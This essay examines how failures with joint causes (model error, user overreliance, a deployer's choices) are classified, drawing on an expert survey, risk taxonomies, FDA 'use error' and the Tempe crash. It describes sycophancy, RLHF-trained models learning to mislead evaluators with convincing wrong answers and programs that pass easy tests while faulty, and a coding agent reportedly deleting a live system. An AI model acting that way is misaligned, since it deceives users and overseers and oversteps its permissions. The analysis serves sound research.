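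The label given to a failure is more likely to change safeguards when it shifts costs from one party to another. The bug bounty rules at OpenAI and Google did this on a small scale by paying nothing for reports of hallucinations, which gave outside researchers less reason to look for them. A court's finding that a user was careless shifts much larger sums.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries who was most exposed to 24 types of AI risk and who was most responsible for dealing with them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

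For nearly all the risks, the experts rated AI users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations). They assigned less to users, though Saeri and colleagues describe users' responsibility as at most moderate in one place and moderate to high in another.

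If the experts are right, the parties best placed to prevent harm are often not the ones who suffer it. When users bear all the harm in the first example, for instance, the developer could prevent 500 of harm for 200 but gains nothing by doing so. Competition can make this worse, since a developer that spends more on safety may lose ground to one that doesn't. Saeri and colleagues also warn that when many parties share responsibility, it's possible that none of them will take it, which resembles the problem of two sides who can't tell which of them is the cheapest avoider.

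Overreliance ranked eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th when those who knew about each risk rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The scale measured harms such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, so it may have missed a gradual loss of judgement, which one expert described as evolving "silently". The survey also used MIT's category, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, so the rankings aren't only about people who accept wrong answers.

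The survey is good evidence of what these experts believe, but a limited guide to who should build safeguards. Only 9 of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company, so the panel was mostly assigning responsibility to other people. The researchers also asked for a single rating of responsibility, which they defined as a mixture of who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. A developer could get a high score for any of these reasons. The researchers did not ask which safeguards would work.

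Examples with only a developer and a user leave out the companies that buy or license models. One expert, commenting on overreliance, wrote that developers may have the primary responsibility "in some sense", but that these companies can ignore even effective safeguards and have incentives to do so. For example, a hospital might switch off a prompt that makes doctors give their own diagnosis first, because it slows them down. If the law then blamed only the developer and the doctor, the hospital would have little reason to switch it back on.

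## How should classifications of AI failure record harm with joint causes?

Suppose a diagnostic model makes an error, the hospital has switched off the prompt that asks doctors for their own opinion first, and a doctor accepts the error. A useful record of the patient's injury would include all three facts. The best-known general classifications of AI risk have trouble recording all three, because most were designed to sort dangers in advance, not to describe how a particular harm came about.

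### Where a well-meaning user fits

A lawyer who trusts a chatbot and files a brief citing a case it invented is a good test for a classification of AI failures, since nobody involved meant any harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) groups risks into four areas according to how people might reduce them. In misuse, a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, and in a mistake it does so unknowingly. Structural risks come from many people, organisations and systems interacting, so that changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

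The lawyer meant no harm, which rules out misuse, and one search of a legal database would have prevented the harm, which rules out structural risk. The choice between misalignment and mistake depends on what the chatbot "knew". Shah and colleagues use that word very broadly, to include anything researchers could in principle detect inside the model. An invented case might therefore count as misalignment if the model's internal activity showed that it was guessing, and as a mistake if not. The lawyer's failure to look up the case doesn't affect that choice. However, they write that their scheme is "not a categorization" because real cases can mix the areas, and their subject is harm on the scale of humanity, not errors in court filings.

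*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms to society by accountability, but its criteria are all about the technology's creators: whether they were a single group, and whether they expected a major impact, expected a substantial risk, intended harm or worked for a state. If a popular chatbot kept inventing cases on a large enough scale to harm society, *TASRA* would classify the result as "worse than expected" if the chatbot's maker hadn't foreseen a substantial risk, and as "willful indifference" if it had. Warning users could even make the maker look worse, since the warning is some evidence that it foresaw the problem.

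*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers both the model's error and the user's trust, but in different chapters. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It gives invented precedents in legal briefs as an example of hallucination, under malfunctions, and covers automation bias under systemic risks, in a discussion of human autonomy. The malfunctions chapter does mention that users tend to trust confident answers, but anyone who counted cases by chapter would attribute a brief with invented precedents to the model.

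Another example they classify as a hallucination is a non-existent reduced fare for bereaved passengers, which looks like the Air Canada case. In that case, the fare existed but the chatbot got its terms wrong. It may have been repeating text that an employee wrote, so even calling the error a hallucination is a guess.

IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by whether they originate in a model's input, in its operation, in its output, or outside the technology. It defines over-reliance as a person putting too much trust in a model, yet lists it as an output risk. That makes sense if the wording of an answer caused the trust, but not if a manager's deadline did. The atlas also links its hallucination entry to OWASP's old Overreliance entry, although it has an over-reliance entry of its own. Someone who used that link to merge the two lists could count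 the same event as the model's failure in one and the person's in the other.

MIT's category for overreliance, which Saeri and colleagues used in their survey, is under the neutral heading of human-computer interaction. But its definition begins with users "anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems", which again describes the failure as the user's mistake.

These schemes can still help with planning research. Critch and Russell point out that a classification can cover every harm but be useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. They think a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests what to do about them. For a harm that has already happened, that means recording enough about the user's part to show what could have changed it.

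### When misplaced trust is an alignment failure

Some misplaced trust starts in the model's training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training favours answers with high predicted ratings. If people give high ratings to wrong answers that sound right, the model can learn to give answers that sound right even when they are wrong.

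Sycophancy is the usual example of harm with joint causes. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which human raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls sycophancy a prominent example of misalignment, and Shah and colleagues also classify it as misalignment. A person who believes a flattering answer has overrelied on the model by the usual definition, but the developer's training helped produce that belief.

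Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the same thing happens when answers are plainly right or wrong. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in their pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

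People then judged answers from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes for each question and could see the passage. The 10 student programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
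|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. If the programming model made the same number of errors as before, people would miss about 62% more of them (47.9/29.6 = 1.62). The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the increase. Those programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones could pass all the tests people wrote for them.

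Later work has weakened the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models hadn't seen the passages at all, so they couldn't recognise correct answers, and the model had little to learn except persuasion.

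Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model enough of the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other version of the question task. Some of the programming prompts were also cut short, but in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of their critique, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect on programs.

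In the same post, Wen's team replies that cutting text short is common, and that hiding the passage imitates human raters who have no time to read it. That is a fair description of some raters, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and did not mention these limits. The two question rows in the table are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, while the programming row is somewhat better. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew fits that description.

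A user's attempt to check an answer can run into the same problem. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers, although the question gave them no new information. A user who double-checks by asking the chatbot again could therefore lose a correct answer. The researchers suspect that RLHF is the cause but could not look inside the models to confirm it.

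### Why not call all of it misalignment?

If "misalignment" covered every case of misplaced trust, it would stop being a useful word. The Amazon engineer who followed advice from an outdated wiki trusted a wrong answer, but the AI tool may have reported the page accurately, and the fix was to update the wiki. Shah and colleagues recommend treating a possibly misaligned system as an untrusted insider, with close monitoring and limited access, which would not correct an outdated page. Under that definition, counts of misalignment would also rise as more people used AI, even if the models were improving.

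Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment can also be too narrow, because it depends on what the developer intended. If a company deliberately trained a chatbot to flatter people because flattery sells, the flattery would not count as misalignment, even though it would mislead users just as badly as accidental flattery.

As a compromise, classifications could reasonably count overreliance as an alignment failure when training likely led the model, against the developer's intentions, to make a wrong answer more convincing than its own information justified. Researchers can test part of this by showing people the same wrong answer in different words, much as Poelitz and colleagues did with their puzzle. GPT-4o's flattery would probably count, but the old wiki page would not. A confidently invented court case might or might not count, and most incident reports lack the evidence to settle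 it. Classifications would do better to record separately whether the model encouraged the trust than to depend entirely on that judgment.

### "Use error" and the Tempe crash

Medical-device regulators have dealt with similar cases for decades. They generally write "use error" instead of "user error", a term that blames the person before anyone has examined the device. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance defines a use error as something a user did or failed to do that the manufacturer didn't expect. It must also have led to a result that the user didn't expect, that caused or could have caused harm, and that wasn't due solely to a device failure.

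Suppose a nurse sets a drug pump to 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5.0 because the decimal point is hard to see. Calling this a "use error" leaves open whether the display, the training or the nurse's haste was the problem. The FDA expects manufacturers to look for such errors before they sell the pump, and it recommends a final test with at least 15 people from each main user group. If the test reveals a dangerous error, the best remedy is to change the design, followed by adding a protective measure, and then by warnings and training. AI companies whose main protection is a notice telling people to check every answer are relying on the least preferred of these remedies.

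The international standard for device usability, IEC 62366-1, also has a category for "abnormal use", which is deliberate conduct that the manufacturer could not reasonably design against. One of the lawyers in the Mata case told the court he hadn't known ChatGPT could invent cases. His conduct sounds like use error, at least until other people began asking whether the cases were real. A lawyer who knows ChatGPT can invent cases and files unchecked citations anyway is closer to abnormal use.

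The method is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a pump, because a pump has a short list of intended tasks to test. Bagehorn and colleagues include "incomplete usage definition" among their risks because it's hard to know which dangers matter when a model can serve many purposes. But a company that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about fares knows the purpose quite well.

Classifications of AI failure could follow transport investigators, who record several causes in one finding. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's poor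 risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's impairment, her crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's inadequate supervision of the testing.

The finding includes the operator, the company, the pedestrian and the state, but it doesn't directly mention the software's error. The investigators had found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Someone who classified the crash from the probable-cause statement alone could miss the AI system's failure. A record therefore needs a separate field for each kind of cause, because an empty field is easier to notice than an omission from a list.

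### A record with five fields

The illustrative record below has separate fields for the system's error, the person's acceptance of it, anything in the design or training that encouraged the acceptance, the missing check, and whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. MIT's Entity field allows one main cause, and CSET's mechanisms allow several but don't identify who could have stopped the harm. The record doesn't divide the harm into percentages, because each necessary cause can account for the whole of a joint harm.

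| Field | Air Canada | Mata v. Avianca | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's error | Told a customer he could claim the bereavement fare after travel | Invented court decisions, then confirmed that one was real | Reportedly chose to delete and recreate a live system; Amazon has not confirmed this |
| Person's acceptance | The customer bought full-price tickets | The lawyers filed the brief without looking up the cases | Engineers reportedly let Kiro make the changes; unknown whether anyone read the plan |
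| Did design or training encourage it? | Yes, the answer was on the airline's own website | Partly, because the chatbot vouched for its own invention | Unknown; managers had set a target for using Kiro |
| Missing check | Testing the chatbot against the airline's policy | Looking up each case in a legal database | A second person's review, or a role that couldn't delete the system |
| Cheapest prevention | Air Canada | The lawyers | Whoever at Amazon granted the access |

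A single label could group the Air Canada and Mata cases together, either as hallucinations or as overreliance. With five fields, the cases have similar entries in the first fields but different entries in the last, because the airline could most easily have caught the error in Air Canada, while the lawyers could most easily have caught the one in Mata.

The gaps in the Kiro column are more useful than its entries. Amazon's explanation, "user error", is based on the engineer's access, which belongs in the last two rows. It leaves the first three rows unsettled, and Amazon could probably fill them in from its own logs. The target for using Kiro is weak evidence of encouragement, because pressure to use a tool isn't the same as pressure to approve its plans without reading them.

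The field for cheapest prevention needs the most care, because the answer can change with the number of incidents. The lawyers in Mata could have prevented that one mistake most cheaply. After more than 1,500 similar cases, it might be cheaper for the companies that make these tools, or the courts' electronic filing systems, to check automatically that every cited case exists. Whoever fills in the field should specify whether the answer is for one incident or for all incidents of that type.

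The same record can cover other failures if some fields can be left empty. Probably nobody accepted Claude's false homicide tip, so its acceptance field would be empty. If a radiologist overruled a correct AI, the record would show the rejection of a right answer and leave the system error field empty.

### Would different people fill it in the same way?

Coders would probably agree about some fields more than others. A court can establish whether a lawyer looked up a case, but it takes judgement to decide whether a chatbot's wording encouraged the lawyer or what would have been the easiest way to prevent the mistake. No one has tested these five fields, so it would be sensible for two people to code the same hundred or so incidents separately before a database adopts the fields.

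Single labels don't avoid this problem, although they can hide it. Suppose two people label 100 incidents "AI" or "human". They both choose "AI" for 60 and "human" for 10, and they split the other 30 evenly, so each has used "AI" 75 times. They agree on 70%, which sounds respectable. But two people who used the labels that often at random would agree on 62.5%:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, adjusts for this:

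(0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20

The coders' kappa is only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They may have agreed about everything that happened in the 30 disputed cases and differed only over which cause was the "main" one. With separate fields, a database could publish a kappa for each, so readers would know which fields to rely on and which to treat with caution. MIT's pooled score for its causal codes doesn't let readers make that distinction.

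### What if the facts are missing?

Public reports of most incidents won't contain enough information to complete the record, so "unknown" has to be an acceptable answer and every count has to include it. If the design encouraged people to accept the AI's output in 40 of 100 records, did not in 20, and is unknown in the other 40, the true share could be anything from 40% to 80%. Requiring guesses for the unknown cases wouldn't narrow that range.

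The gaps will also tend to make users look worse. Court rulings and news reports cover the user's conduct better than the product's design, so the acceptance field will have more entries than the encouragement field, and a careless reader could conclude that encouragement is rare. Regulators could partly correct this by requiring companies that report a serious incident to include what the user saw on the screen and which checks were active.

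### Does shared blame let everyone off?

The worry is reasonable, because people do use each other's involvement to avoid blame. Critch and Russell call their first type of risk "diffusion of responsibility", and their example is the 2010 "flash crash". Trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of US shares by more than a trillion dollars within minutes, and no single company was primarily responsible.

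Most of the joint harms in incident databases have far fewer participants, and the last field of the record is for the name of one of them. Adding a cause also doesn't diminish the others. If a hospital switched off a safeguard, that is a reason to make it switch the safeguard back on, but the doctor may still have been careless. The NTSB handles this by addressing each recommendation to a particular organisation. After the Tempe crash, it made recommendations to Uber, Arizona and the federal road safety regulator, among others.

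The court cases after Tempe suggest a different danger, that only the person nearest the failure may have to answer for it. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB had named several contributors, but only the operator, who was in the car, was convicted. A list of causes can't prevent that. Noting next to the last field what the party named there has done since would help readers see when it happens.
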